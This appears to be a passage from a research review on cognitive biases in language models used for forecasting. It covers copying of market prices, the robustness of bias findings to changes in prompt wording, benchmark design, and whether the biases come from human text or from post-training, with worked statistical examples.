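A single forecast cannot show whether a model has copied a price or reached the same number independently. A researcher can find out by changing the price in the prompt and leaving everything else the same. For probabilities, the index should use log-odds, as Jhang's slopes for base rates do. Suppose a model answers 30% when the prompt gives a price of 20%, and 50% when it gives a price of 60%:

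(log-odds of 50% − log-odds of 30%) / (log-odds of 60% − log-odds of 20%) ≈ 0.85 / 1.79 ≈ 0.47

The price received a little under half the weight. A model that copied it exactly would have an index of 1.

A model that weighs a price should also consider the price's source and age. To test for this, the researcher can attribute the same 20% to a random-number generator, to a market with a dozen small bets, and to one where people have staked millions. The index should be zero for the generator and highest for the large market. If the prime minister resigned this morning, a model that has read the news should depart from yesterday's price. A model whose index stays at 0.8 in all these cases isn't copying the price exactly, but it is ignoring how much evidence the price provides.

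How much weight a price deserves depends on how accurate it is and on how accurate the model would be without it. Suppose the typical error is m for the model and c for the market, neither is systematically too high or too low, and their errors are unrelated. The weight on the price that gives the smallest expected squared error is

m² / (m² + c²)

If the model is typically off by 15 points and the market by 10, the market price should get 225/325, or 69%, of the weight. The combined forecast is then typically off by 8.3 points, less than either alone.

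Errors are rarely unrelated, because the model and the traders read much of the same news. With a correlation of r between the errors, the best weight becomes

(m² − r × m × c) / (m² + c² − 2 × r × m × c)

In the same example, this reaches 100% when r is two-thirds. The model would then be most accurate if it copied the price exactly, because its own research would contain no useful information that the price didn't already reflect. An index close to 1 for a market price is therefore a bias only when the price deserves less weight than the model gives it.

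### What copying costs

Copying a market price can make an assistant's forecast more accurate but less useful. Someone who consults the assistant to improve on the price can already see it, so a forecast that repeats it may get a good Brier score without telling them anything new.

The user may also count the price twice. Suppose an assistant's own research points to 60% and the market price is 30%. A user who trusts both equally wants the average, 45%. But the assistant has seen the price and gives it 80% of the weight, so it answers 36%. The user mistakes this for an independent opinion and averages it with the price to get 33%, which gives the assistant's research 10% of the weight instead of half.

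This loss of accuracy is larger when several assistants' forecasts are averaged. The table continues the example in which the market is typically off by 10 points and an assistant that hasn't seen the market price is typically off by 15. There are now five assistants, and their errors are assumed to be unrelated to one another and to the market's.

| Forecast | Typical error, in points |
|---|---|
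| Market price alone | 10.0 |
| One assistant that has not seen the price | 15.0 |
| One assistant that gives the price 80% of the weight | 8.5 |
| Average of five that have not seen the price | 6.7 |
| Average of five that each give the price 80% of the weight | 8.1 |
| Average of five that have not seen the price, then combined with it | 5.6 |

Showing the price to one assistant nearly halves its error, but showing it to all five makes their average forecast less accurate. All five forecasts then share the price's error, which averaging doesn't remove, so even the average of a thousand such forecasts would typically be off by 8 points.

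Real assistants share training data and news sources, so their errors are correlated and averaging five of them helps less. If the correlation were 0.5, the average would be off by 11.6 points without the price and 8.3 with it. Adding the price only at the end would still give the best result, with an error of 7.6 points.

A developer who wants new information from an assistant should therefore get its forecast before showing it the price. Cassi's system can record that first forecast because it checks the forecast against the price afterwards. An assistant that can search the web may still find the price when the prompt omits it, since news articles about elections and central banks often quote the odds.

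An assistant can be less accurate than the market price and still improve the forecast when the two are combined, as the assistant with a typical error of 15 points did with a price that was off by 10. So Dominus's finding that most ForecastBench entries did worse than the price in their prompt does not mean they are worthless. A fairer test is to choose a weight for the assistant on one set of resolved questions, then check on another set whether the blend beats the price alone. An assistant that only copies the price will fail this test, however good its Brier score is.

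## Whether the findings survive a change of prompt

Any test of a model for bias uses one of many possible prompts. A researcher can vary the prompt by rewording the problem while keeping its logic, adding an instruction such as "think step by step" or "beware of anchoring", or asking for the answer in another form, such as five estimates instead of one. If a model has a stable bias, the error should persist when the problem is reworded. Added instructions and different answer formats also matter in practice, because they are the remedies a user is most likely to try.

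### New names and missing clues

The early experiments on wording used conjunction problems. In *A Peek into Token Bias*, Jiang, Xie and colleagues (2024) made small changes to such problems and checked whether the models' answers shifted in a predictable direction. One problem describes Kai, a community leader of Pacific Islander descent who wants to preserve his cultural heritage. The options are that he is a law enforcement worker, or that he is a law enforcement worker and participates in cultural preservation organisations. The altered version replaces the second option's added detail with learning to play the ukulele. The researchers meant this to be irrelevant, although the ukulele is associated with Pacific Islander culture.

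Other changes affected only names, such as replacing Taylor Swift with "Lauren" in a problem about a concert tour. The researchers also showed models a solved example before a new problem, and changed the name of the example's main character from Linda to Bob. In one case they quote, GPT-4 solved the new problem after the Linda example but failed after the equivalent Bob example.

Jiang and colleagues compared each problem with its own altered version, so that differences in difficulty between problems would not matter. Suppose a model answers 100 pairs. It gets both versions right or both wrong in 80 of them, only the original right in 15, and only the altered version right in 5. The 80 matching pairs carry no information about the change. If the change made no difference, the other 20 should split about evenly, and the test statistic is

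z = (5 − 15) / √(5 + 15) ≈ −2.2,

which chance would produce in about one case in 40. From tests like this, the researchers concluded that most models of the time owed their success on classic problems largely to familiar surface patterns.

Such a shift shows that something besides the conjunction rule affects the answer, but not what it is. In the Taylor Swift problem, the options are that her first show is a flop, or that it is a flop but she eventually sells over a million tickets for the tour. Swift would almost certainly sell a million tickets even after a bad first night, so the two options are nearly equally probable. For an unknown Lauren, the second option is much less probable than the first. A model that estimated each probability with some random error would therefore choose the wrong option more often for Swift, even if famous names had no special effect on it.

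Chadimová, Jurášek and Kliegr (2024), in *Meaningless is better*, replaced the suggestive words in a problem with codes. In the original, by Suri and colleagues, a woman with long hair and a colourful coat sits reading in a café, and the model must judge whether she is more likely to be an artist or an artist who likes to read. With the codes, the options became "X is b321" and "X is b321 who likes to 4l5i". The researchers gave the original to GPT-3.5, Microsoft's Copilot, Gemini and Llama 2 in 20 separate chats each, and each coded version in 10 chats per model. The codes reduced conjunction errors, including when the problem was presented as a table.

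The result fits the theory that the models had judged by resemblance, since codes leave a model no resemblance to judge by. But replacing words with codes also makes a story look like a logic exercise, which may lead a model to apply the rule. Either way, the method is of little use for forecasting, because a model can't estimate whether a candidate will lose an election without knowing who the candidate is.

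### Reciting the answer to a different problem

If models pass the Linda problem because they have memorised it, they should fail when a small change makes the memorised answer wrong. Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, tested this with "unpuzzles", well-known puzzles edited slightly so that the answer becomes obvious. Their version of Linda's description ends with "She is active in the feminist movement." The options are that she is a bank teller or that she is active in the feminist movement. The second must be true because the description states it.

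OpenAI's reasoning model o1 chose the bank teller. Its answer quoted the two options of the "classic form" and correctly explained that a conjunction cannot be more probable than one of its parts, but neither option it was given was a conjunction. This mistake is the opposite of the human one, and a marker who counted every "bank teller" answer as a sign of sound reasoning would have given o1 full credit.

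The researchers edited 97 puzzles in this way. For 64 of them, they also wrote a version that kept the easy logic but changed the setting. For example, chameleons changing colour became football fans changing teams. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on those 64 puzzles.

| Model | Original puzzle | Easy version, familiar wording | Easy version, new setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58 | 33 | 52 |
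| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 67 | 55 | 63 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72 | 55 | 66 |
| o1 | 77 | 50 | 59 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80 | 67 | 73 |
| o3 | 73 | 75 | 80 |

Every model except o3 did worse on the easy version than on the hard original, and even o3's score fell on the full set of 97, from 87.6% to 74.2%. All of the models did better without the familiar wording.

The method exaggerates both effects. The researchers told the puzzle writers to check that large models still gave the old solution to the edited puzzle, and to try again if the models did not. When a model rewrote a puzzle in a new setting, the researchers kept the result only if that model could then solve it. The scores are therefore a poor measure of how often models fail on easy problems in general. The written solutions are better evidence of memorisation. Human readers judged that o1 had reproduced the solution to the original puzzle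 almost exactly, and reached a wrong conclusion, in 22 of its 97 answers.

Memorising a test can thus hide a model's bias or cause an error. It hid a bias in the 2024 chatbots that solved the Linda problem but failed on Mary, the vegetarian with three dogs, and it caused o1's error about the bank teller. All these models are obsolete, and the newest in the table was among the least affected. But later models may have learned the unpuzzles too, so a good score on the unpuzzles today would be hard to interpret.

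### Telling a model how to think

Forecasters can give an assistant advice along with the question, and much of the usual advice comes from research on people. In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested whether such advice works on language models. They wrote a plain prompt that asked only for a probability and 37 variants that each added or changed one thing. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.1 405B answered 100 ForecastBench questions with every prompt. The questions resolved in December 2024, months after the models' training data ended.

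The table shows some of the variants. A negative change in the Brier score is an improvement. The last column gives the average distance of the forecasts from 50%, which was 13.4 points with the plain prompt.

| Added instruction | Change in Brier score | Distance from 50%, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Say in how many of 100 similar cases the event would occur | −0.014 | 15.2 |
| Start from the historical frequency of similar events, then adjust | −0.011 | 15.9 |
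| Reason step by step | −0.011 | 17.2 |
| Combine several reference classes | −0.004 | 13.9 |
| Beware of overconfidence | 0.000 | 13.7 |
| Do not be influenced by initial values | +0.001 | 11.9 |
| Start from a prior and update it by Bayes' rule | +0.030 | 19.9 |
| Propose five answers, evaluate them, select the best | +0.033 | 17.5 |

The models' average scores were between 0.208 and 0.227, so the two base-rate prompts that ranked highest improved accuracy by roughly 5% to 6%. The evidence for even this gain is weak. Before correction, their p-values are about 0.010 and 0.039, but testing 37 prompts will produce a few such results by chance. Correcting for this raises the p-values to 0.13 and 0.25. (Schoenegger and colleagues appear to have applied the correction twice, which gives 0.77 for both.) A simpler analysis found both gains significant after correction, but it overstates the certainty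 because it treated about 390 forecasts per prompt as independent when they concern only 100 events.

The base-rate prompts also lowered the average forecast from 45.3% to about 43%. If most of the events did not happen, as is common on forecasting sites, a general downward shift would have improved the score even if the models had found no useful base rate for any question.

The harm from the "Bayesian reasoning" prompt is much clearer, and the spread of the forecasts suggests where it came from. The average Brier score over a set of questions equals

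variance of the forecasts + variance of the outcomes − 2 × covariance of forecasts and outcomes + (average forecast − average outcome)².

If a prompt makes forecasts more extreme without making them better informed, the first term, the variance of the forecasts, grows and the covariance stays the same. The standard deviation of the forecasts was 0.185 with the plain prompt and 0.250 with the Bayesian one. That adds 0.250² − 0.185² ≈ 0.028 to the score, nearly all of the observed increase of 0.030. The models apparently wrote out updates that moved their forecasts a long way for no good reason. Step-by-step reasoning also made forecasts more extreme. By the same calculation, that would have worsened the score by about 0.015, but the score improved, so some of the added confidence was justified.

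Explicit Bayesian updates also did worse than informal ones in Murphy's experiment, where the inputs to Bayes' rule were rough guesses.

In a second study on the same 100 questions, the researchers added o1 and the smaller o1-mini and tested 18 longer prompts. Some combined the most promising instructions from the first study, some came from OpenAI's and Anthropic's automatic prompt-writing tools, and others came from published forecasting systems. None improved accuracy significantly. Combining the instructions to start from a base rate and to reason step by step produced no gain, although each had seemed to gain 0.011 alone. A prompt written by superforecasters made the forecasts worse by 0.023. With this prompt, the model had to invent two or three related statements and estimate the odds of the event if each were true. Other systems have had trouble with conditional questions of this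 kind.

The models in both studies had to answer from memory. An assistant with web search may benefit more from an instruction to start with the base rate, because it can look that rate up.

The warning about initial values is a weak test of whether models can resist anchoring. The prompts contained no planted number, so the warning had little to counteract, and the study measured only accuracy. Lou and Sun tested this more directly, and the models' answers still moved towards hints that the prompt had told them to ignore.

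Models told to disregard information can also overcorrect. People who know how a situation turned out tend to overstate how predictable the outcome was, an error called hindsight bias. Jhang gave models 90 everyday situations, told them what had happened next, and asked them to ignore this and predict from the situation alone. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash at both reasoning settings then rated the outcome as less likely, on average, than when they had not been told it. For Gemini, the difference was about two points at the low setting and four at the high one. Sonnet's estimates were 3.9 points higher without the instruction to ignore the outcome. Overcorrection would explain the lower ratings, but Jhang notes that the situations come from a public dataset and that the wording of the question may have played a part.

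### Asking for several estimates

Averaging several estimates by the same person can improve accuracy, so it may help to ask a model for more than one number. Jhang mainly compared asking for a single answer with asking for five weighted estimates, and the effect depended on the model. In one task, the prompt stated that an outcome had happened and then asked how likely it was, so the right answer was close to 100%. Asking for five estimates moved gpt-oss-120b's answers 10.7 points further from 100% and Sonnet's 4.2 points closer. The gpt-oss-120b result was the only one of the study's 45 preregistered tests that clearly exceeded the smallest effect Jhang had decided in advance was worth caring about. The format's effect on anchoring was split in the same way.

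A later preregistered experiment tested the parts of the format separately. Four models, none with a reasoning mode switched on, answered two kinds of problem with exact solutions. The first was the familiar calculation from a base rate, a hit rate and a false-alarm rate. The second required combining the success rates of two groups, which the prompt gave as either success rates or failure rates. The table gives the average error in percentage points.

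| Request | Base-rate problems | Two-group problems |
|---|---|---|
| One estimate | 5.1 | 7.9 |
| Work through the arithmetic, then one estimate | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| Several estimates | 7.8 | 0.1 |
| Several estimates with weights | 10.5 | 2.1 |

Asking for several estimates made the base-rate answers worse and the two-group answers better. The improvement with weighted estimates came almost entirely from Gemma 4. For the other three models, the error on two-group problems rose by an average of 2.8 points.

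Asking the model for weights raised its error on base-rate problems by 2.75 points. The request must have changed the estimates, because when Jhang averaged the numbers from those answers with and without their weights, the results differed by less than 0.1 points. Five numbers in one answer are also a poor substitute for five separate runs, because the model generates each number with the earlier ones in its context.

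Changing the answer scale reduced copying but made the answers less accurate. When the models answered on a scale of 0 to 100, 31% of responses matched a percentage given in the problem. On scales of 0 to 13 or 0 to 15, the share fell to 1% or 2%, but the average error rose by nearly seven points. Counting only the copied numbers would therefore have made the change look like an improvement.

Jhang's smaller trials of a promising format gave mixed results. In a pilot with four problems, GPT-4o-mini's average error fell from 10.9 points to 7.3 when it gave one estimate first and then five more in ascending order. In a larger experiment with a similar format, the same model's error was 19.3 points, compared with 15.7 when it gave a single estimate. When Jhang tested the format's two components separately in a preregistered experiment on four models, neither had a reliable overall effect.

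### What the large test sets measure

Results from a few dozen problems may not hold for other problems, so two research groups generated thousands of tests. Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, built 30,000 tests of 30 biases from 200 management decisions and gave them to 20 models. Each test has two versions that differ only in the part meant to cause the bias. In an anchoring test, a marketing manager decides what percentage of a resource to allocate to promoting a new service. One version asks only for the percentage, and the other first asks whether it should be more than 87%.

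The researchers tested 20 models for 30 biases and found each bias in at least some of the models. This finding is weaker than it sounds because each bias had 20 chances to appear. The direction of a bias can also depend on the prompt. According to Jhang, the models in this study preferred change on average, whereas John Horton and colleagues used different prompts and found the preference for the status quo that people usually show. Jhang's own prompts stated that the status quo had been chosen at random, and the tests confirmed no effect in either direction.

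In *The Bias is in the Details*, Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025) collected 2.8 million answers from 45 models to 220 kinds of scenario covering eight biases. The share of biased answers ranged from 17.8% for OpenAI's o4-mini to 57.3% for Qwen2.5-0.5B, one of the smallest models. They wrote each scenario at five levels of detail. Level 1 is a bare question, level 2 adds context and a clear instruction, levels 3 and 4 add subtasks and a description of a good answer, and level 5 adds relevant facts. The table gives the percentage of biased answers, averaged over the models.

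| Bias | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Availability (judging by what comes easily to mind) | 28 | 18 | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| Anchoring | 39 | 35 | 38 | 38 | 36 |
| Representativeness | 56 | 60 | 50 | 49 | 52 |
| Overattribution (blaming character, not circumstances) | 33 | 42 | 48 | 45 | 46 |
| All eight biases | 39 | 37 | 36 | 35 | 35 |

Adding detail to the prompt halved one bias, barely affected anchoring and made overattribution considerably more common. The average over all eight biases hides these differences, so advice to "write a more detailed prompt" is too general to be useful.

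The percentages are not error rates, because the study can count a reasonable guess as biased. One of its examples of representativeness bias concerns an electrician and a therapist, one in overalls and boots and the other in dress trousers and a shirt. The study counts anyone who guesses that the therapist is the one in dress trousers as biased, because either could be. But clothes are evidence about a person's job, and Bayes' rule requires a forecaster to use them. Kahneman and Tversky's participants went wrong by giving too little weight to the numbers of engineers and lawyers, not by giving some weight to the description.

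Guessing also inflates the bias figures. If a model must choose between flying and driving, and only "driving" counts as biased, a model that picks at random will look biased half the time. The 57.3% for a very small model may therefore reflect guessing more than any human-like tendency. Malberg's design is less affected, because a model that guesses at random should give similar answers, on average, to both versions of a test.

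### Designing a sound test

A sound test needs new items, because a published problem may be in the training data of the next model. It also needs several wordings, and the arithmetic of sampling shows why one is not enough. Suppose a researcher wants to measure how far an anchor moves a model's forecasts. The effect varies from question to question with a standard deviation of 10 points, from one wording of the prompt to another with a standard deviation of 4, and from run to run with a standard deviation of 5. If these sources of variation are independent and every question appears in every wording, the typical error of the measured average is

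√(4² / wordings + 10² / questions + 5² / total answers).

| Questions | Wordings | Runs of each | Total answers | Typical error, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 1 | 20 | 4.7 |
| 20 | 1 | 25 | 500 | 4.6 |
| 100 | 1 | 5 | 500 | 4.1 |
| 100 | 5 | 1 | 500 | 2.1 |

With a single wording, the error cannot fall below 4 points, even with a million answers. Repeating the same 20 questions 25 times adds almost no precision. At least part of the test still needs repeated runs, because there is no other way to measure how much of an apparent bias is random variation.

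Researchers also need to record which model answered and with what settings. Chadimová and colleagues used Copilot in a mode called "accurate", and nobody can now repeat the experiment on the same system. Jhang lists the exact model identifiers and reasoning settings, which matter because the two settings of Gemini 3.8 Flash gave different results. Even so, researchers cannot record every detail. Companies can add hidden instructions to a user's prompt, and in one of Jhang's later experiments, requests to gpt-oss-120b could switch between two hosting services with no record of which one answered.

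## Inherited from people, or produced by the model's own training

An error that survives several wordings is a real feature of a model, but its survival does not show where it came from. The usual explanation is that models picked up their errors from people. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CogBias*, give a cautious version of it. Spelled out, the argument has three steps:

- People's writing contains errors about probability.
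- Language models learn to predict what people write.
- Models therefore make the same errors.

Each step is only partly true. People do write overconfident and over-detailed predictions, but most writing contains no probabilities at all. The students who chose the feminist bank teller answered a question that hardly anyone sees outside a psychology experiment. Books and websites that present the Linda problem usually include the correct answer and an explanation, so a model that imitates this text perfectly will get the problem right. To inherit the bias, the model has to learn something more general from ordinary writing, such as treating a good fit as a sign of high probability, and then apply it to new cases like Mary, the vegetarian with three dogs.

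A model trained to predict text learns which kind of text follows which kind of opening, rather than how the average writer writes. It tends to give a textbook answer when a question looks like an exam exercise, but may not when the question reads like gossip about a neighbour. This would explain why GPT-4o applied Bayes' rule to the question about Jason, the professor who resembled a computer scientist, only when Li and Rui asked for a "posterior probability".

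A model that has learned perfectly how people answer may still make their mistakes more or less often than they do. Suppose 60% of the answers people would write to some question contain the same mistake. A model that picks among those answers in proportion to how common they are will make the mistake 60% of the time, but a model that always gives the most common answer will make it every time. If only 40% of the answers contain the mistake and the rest are correct, the second model will never make it. Comparing error rates therefore can't settle whether a model inherited a bias from people. The direction of the error and the conditions that bring it out are better evidence.

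During post-training, developers can reward correct answers wherever software can check them, as it can for the mammogram problem. They cannot do this for a forecast until the event has happened, and they can never do it for a question of taste. If models absorb human errors from text, post-training should remove those errors first from problems with checkable answers.

### Beliefs and preferences

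Bini, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, found roughly this pattern. They put 16 questions, most of them from classic experiments, to 12 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, 100 times each. Ten questions were about beliefs, including one on base rates and one on anchoring, and six were about preferences. In one preference question, someone receives $1,000 and then chooses between gaining $500 for certain and an even chance of gaining $1,000 or nothing. In a second version, they receive $2,000 and choose between losing $500 for certain and an even chance of losing $1,000 or nothing. Both versions offer the same final amounts, either $1,500 for certain or an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000. Most people take the certain amount in the first version and gamble in the second, which is inconsistent with the standard economic theory of rational choice.

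Newer and larger models answered the belief questions more rationally. Gemini 1.0 Pro gave mostly rational answers to two of the ten questions, the newer but small Gemini 1.5 Flash to five, and the large Gemini 1.5 Pro to all ten. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus each gave mostly rational answers to eight, and Llama 3 70B to five. On the preference questions, newer and larger models instead answered more like humans. Claude 2 gave mostly human-like answers to one of the six questions, Claude 3 Haiku to three, and Claude 3 Opus to four.

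Bini and colleagues suggest that human ratings made the models' preferences more like people's, while more data and computing power helped the models answer the belief questions correctly. They did not test either idea. Memorization could also explain both trends, because published accounts of these experiments give the correct answers to the belief questions and report what most people choose in the preference questions. All 12 models date from 2023 and 2024 and are now obsolete.

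Text explaining an error can make the error more common. In one attempt to correct the models, the researchers added a summary of Kahneman and Tversky's findings on preferences to the prompt and told the models to avoid the mistakes it described. On three preference questions, rational answers fell by about 29% and human-like ones rose by about 20%. Training on textbooks that explain these biases may therefore protect a model from them less than one would expect.

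In another experiment, models predicted the next values of a random series from a chart of 40 values. Each value in such a series keeps, on average, a fixed fraction of the previous value's distance from the mean. If the fraction is 0.2, a value 50 above the mean should be followed by one about 10 above it, and the expected distance five steps after the first value is only 0.016. People expect too much of the distance to remain. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro were nearly right one step ahead but made the same error as people five steps ahead. Telling the models what kind of formula produced the series made their one-step forecasts worse, but the same information had no effect on people in the original study. This difference weakens the case that the shared error has a common cause.

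### Swapping the instruction data

A more direct approach is to change part of a model's training and see whether its biases change. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) took two small base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and two collections of instructions with example answers, Flan, which covers more than a thousand language tasks, and Tulu-2, which consists of conversations with an assistant. They trained each base model on each collection three times, changing only the random settings, and scored the 12 resulting models on 32 biases. Models trained on the same collection should have similar scores if biases come from the instruction data, while models with the same base should have similar scores if biases come from the base model.

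The base model mattered more than the instruction data. The researchers treated each model's 32 scores as a point in space and measured the distances between models. Models with different bases were on average 12% further apart than models with the same base. The difference was 4% when models were grouped by instruction data and 1% when they were grouped at random. Six models that other teams had built from Llama 2 and Mistral also grouped by base model. The researchers concluded that biases come mainly from pretraining, the stage that produces the base model.

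Of the three errors this report covers, only anchoring is among the 32 biases. The table shows the average scores on a scale from −1 to 1, where a positive score means answers moved towards the anchor.

| Base model | Trained on Flan | Trained on Tulu-2 |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| T5-11B | 0.15 | 0.18 |

Changing the base model made more difference than changing the instructions, but chance also had a large effect. The three T5 models trained on Tulu-2 differed only in their random settings, yet they scored 0.28, 0.29 and −0.01. With six runs per base model, the gap between OLMo and T5 could also be due to chance (p ≈ 0.08 on a simple test).

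A bias that comes from pretraining does not necessarily come from people. OLMo and T5 differ in architecture, size and pretraining text, and any of these could explain why their biases differ. *Metacognitive Myopia in LLMs* (2024) attributes many biases to how models compute rather than to their training data or human raters. The experiment also detects only differences between models. If every model learned the same error from human writing to the same degree, that error would not distinguish the two groups.

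Some biases appeared only after the base model was trained further. One test measured belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. On valid arguments, the base versions of OLMo and T5 scored 0.04 and −0.03, while their developers' instruction-trained versions scored −0.32 and 0.50. Itzhak and colleagues think the further training brought out hidden tendencies of the base models. It may equally have created new habits, whose direction depended on the starting model. The training in these experiments used example answers but no ratings or rewards, so the results are weak evidence about the methods developers now rely on most.

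Looking inside the models has not settled the question either. In *CogBias*, Huang and colleagues examined the internal activations of Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B and found directions that separated prompts encouraging a bias from prompts discouraging it. The directions in the two models were almost unrelated, with an average cosine similarity of 0.01 (1 means identical and 0 unrelated). This is not evidence against a shared human source, because each model's internal coordinates are arbitrary, and two separately trained models could learn the same thing and still show unrelated directions.

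### What post-training changes

*OptimismBench* compares base and chat versions of the same model, which isolates the effect of post-training better. Cho and Koshiyama wrote 60 short scenarios, such as a student preparing for an exam. In separate questions, they asked models for the probability of success (the student passes) and of failure (the student does not pass). With probabilities in per cent, they define

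skew = P(success) − (100 − P(failure)) = P(success) + P(failure) − 100.

They call a positive skew optimistic and a negative one pessimistic. Fourteen of the 16 models had a positive skew, from 4.2 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 16.6 for GLM-4.7-flash, a small model from the Chinese company Zhipu. The exceptions were Claude Opus 4.6 at −5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 at −7.7.

These labels are misleading. Cho and Koshiyama introduce the measure with the example of a model that gives a start-up a 70% chance of success and a 15% chance of failure. Its skew is 70 + 15 − 100 = −15, so it counts as pessimistic, but a model that gave success 15% and failure 70% would get the same score. Skew is the negation check with a plus or minus sign, so it shows whether the two probabilities add up to more or less than 100%, but not which of them is too high or too low. The averages below, from a smaller set of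 runs, illustrate the problem.

| Model | Success | Failure | Skew |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 57.3% | 55.8% | +13.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54.2% | 55.5% | +9.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.8% | 56.4% | +6.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 53.8% | 51.2% | +5.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 48.1% | 55.6% | +3.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.4% | 48.9% | −7.7 |

GPT-5.4, Haiku and Gemini 3.1 Pro all count as optimistic, yet on average they rated failure as more likely than success. The models with a positive skew all overrate the outcome named in the question, whether good or bad. We can't tell from these scenarios whether a model is too hopeful, because the students and start-ups are invented and have no outcomes. Malberg and colleagues use "optimism bias" for a different measure, which compares the chance a model gives itself of meeting a good or bad situation with the chance it gives an abstract person.

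Skew is still useful for tracing the effect of post-training. Cho and Koshiyama tested 11 pairs of base and chat models, including five pairs from Alibaba's Qwen family and four from Meta's Llama family. The table shows six of these pairs.

| Model | Base version | Chat version | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | −12.4 | −21.4 | −9.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | +16.1 | +2.1 | −14.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | +16.1 | −0.1 | −16.2 |
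| Llama-3.2-1B | −33.7 | +7.3 | +40.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −6.4 | +18.7 | +25.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | −3.1 | +12.2 | +15.2 |

Post-training lowered the skew in all five Qwen pairs and raised it in all four Llama pairs. Both families learned from human text, so a single human tendency cannot explain changes in opposite directions. The companies' choices of training data, raters and rewards might explain them. Cho and Koshiyama suggest that Qwen's rewards favoured truthfulness and Llama's favoured helpfulness, but they have not tested this. The size of the Llama changes is also uncertain, because the two Llama 3.1 base models gave a usable answer only about 60% of the time.

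These results don't contradict Itzhak's. Changing the example answers may have little effect on a small model's biases, while a company's full post-training changes a model's biases considerably. Itzhak and colleagues also compared whole profiles of 32 biases, and a profile can stay recognisable even if one bias in it changes a great deal.

Comparing languages gives another hint that the skew is not copied directly from human writing. Human writing is more positive in some languages than in others, but the models' skew did not follow that pattern. Across 17 models and six languages, skew typically differed by 7.2 points between models and by 1.5 points between languages for the same model. This is only a hint because a model learns from many languages at once and may carry a tendency from one into another.

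The skew vanished when the question stated the rate. On 15 items with information such as "the acceptance rate is 25%", the average was 0.00 for every model. The models could evidently give matching answers when the prompt gave the number, just as they could use a stated base rate in Jhang's arithmetic problems. The inconsistency appeared when they had to estimate the probability themselves, as forecasting requires.

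Cho and Koshiyama also warned GPT-5.4 that AI systems often overestimate good outcomes and underestimate bad ones. Its average estimate fell by 3.6 points, and they treat this as removing about a third of its 10-point skew. However, the warning doesn't address what skew measures. A model that followed it might lower its estimate of success from 55% to 50% and raise its estimate of failure from 55% to 60%, and the two would still add up to 110%.

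### When the answer is defensible

All of this assumes the models are making mistakes. The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Cognitive bias in large language models* that many of the alleged biases are reasonable responses. He counts a model's answer as biased only if the same answer from a person would violate a genuine standard of good reasoning.

One of his examples concerns base rates. Ruixi Lin and Hwee Tou Ng trained GPT-3 to sort descriptions of pairs of drugs into five categories, one of which was "no interaction". They then replaced the medical terms with "N/A" and expected an unbiased model to choose each category 20% of the time. The fully trained model chose "no interaction" about 72% of the time, and they called this a bias. But about 85% of the interactions in the dataset belonged to that category, and someone who knows nothing else about two drugs should go by the base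 rate. Thorstad concludes that the model, if anything, relied on its experience too little. (A version trained on only 100 examples chose "no interaction" about 98% of the time, which is harder to defend.)

Thorstad makes a similar case about anchoring. Erik Jones and Jacob Steinhardt placed a tempting but wrong piece of code before a programming problem and found that models copied parts of it. Thorstad argues that the code was relevant, because it usually included lines from the correct solution, and that the models had learned mostly from helpful prompts and had no reason to expect a misleading one.

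Thorstad also draws on *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (Dasgupta, Lampinen and colleagues, 2022), which found that models, like people, reasoned more accurately when the content of a problem supported the logical answer. He argues that if people and models work so differently and still give the same odd answers, those answers are more likely to be sensible responses to the problem than a shared mistake. That would be persuasive if the two had developed independently. But models learn from people's writing and could have picked up the mistake there, so the resemblance fits inheritance at least as well as good reasoning.

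Thorstad accepts that framing effects, where equivalent wordings lead to different choices, are real and undesirable. He doesn't assess base-rate neglect and only mentions conjunction errors, but his method applies to both.

### Where the three errors come from

Conjunction errors are hard to defend as misreadings when a model answers in numbers. People who see both options may misread "bank teller", but gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-8B made the error in Jhang's separate calls, where they saw only one option at a time. Their errors were in the same direction as people's, so the models may have learned them from people, but extra noise on complex statements would produce the same pattern. Cho and Koshiyama tested Qwen3-8B's base version, so researchers could also run the conjunction questions on it to see whether the error was there before post-training.

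Inheritance from people is the weaker explanation for how the strongest recent models behave. Random variation could explain both their small conjunction errors and GPT-5's near-total lack of double errors, without the models having learned either pattern from people.

Base-rate neglect is the best evidence for inheritance in the strict sense, because GPT-4o's answers about Jason match the human error in kind and direction. GPT-4o used the stated base rate when the description fitted neither field, so the error evidently did not come from treating Jason as an atypical member of the group. Changing the wording made GPT-4o apply Bayes' rule, which suggests that it had learned one way of answering from ordinary writing about people and another from textbooks. This is an inference from the model's answers, since Li and Rui did not vary its training.

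The models that failed Jhang's story problems may sometimes have repeated the base rate, which is the opposite of neglecting it. Repeating the base rate has no clear human counterpart, and neither do the opposite changes in skew or some models' tendency to overshoot on fast-growing series.

Thorstad's defence of anchoring fails when the prompt states that the number is random. Qwen3-8B still gave such numbers about twice the weight that people usually give an anchor. If it had been imitating human estimates, its answers should have moved much less toward those numbers.

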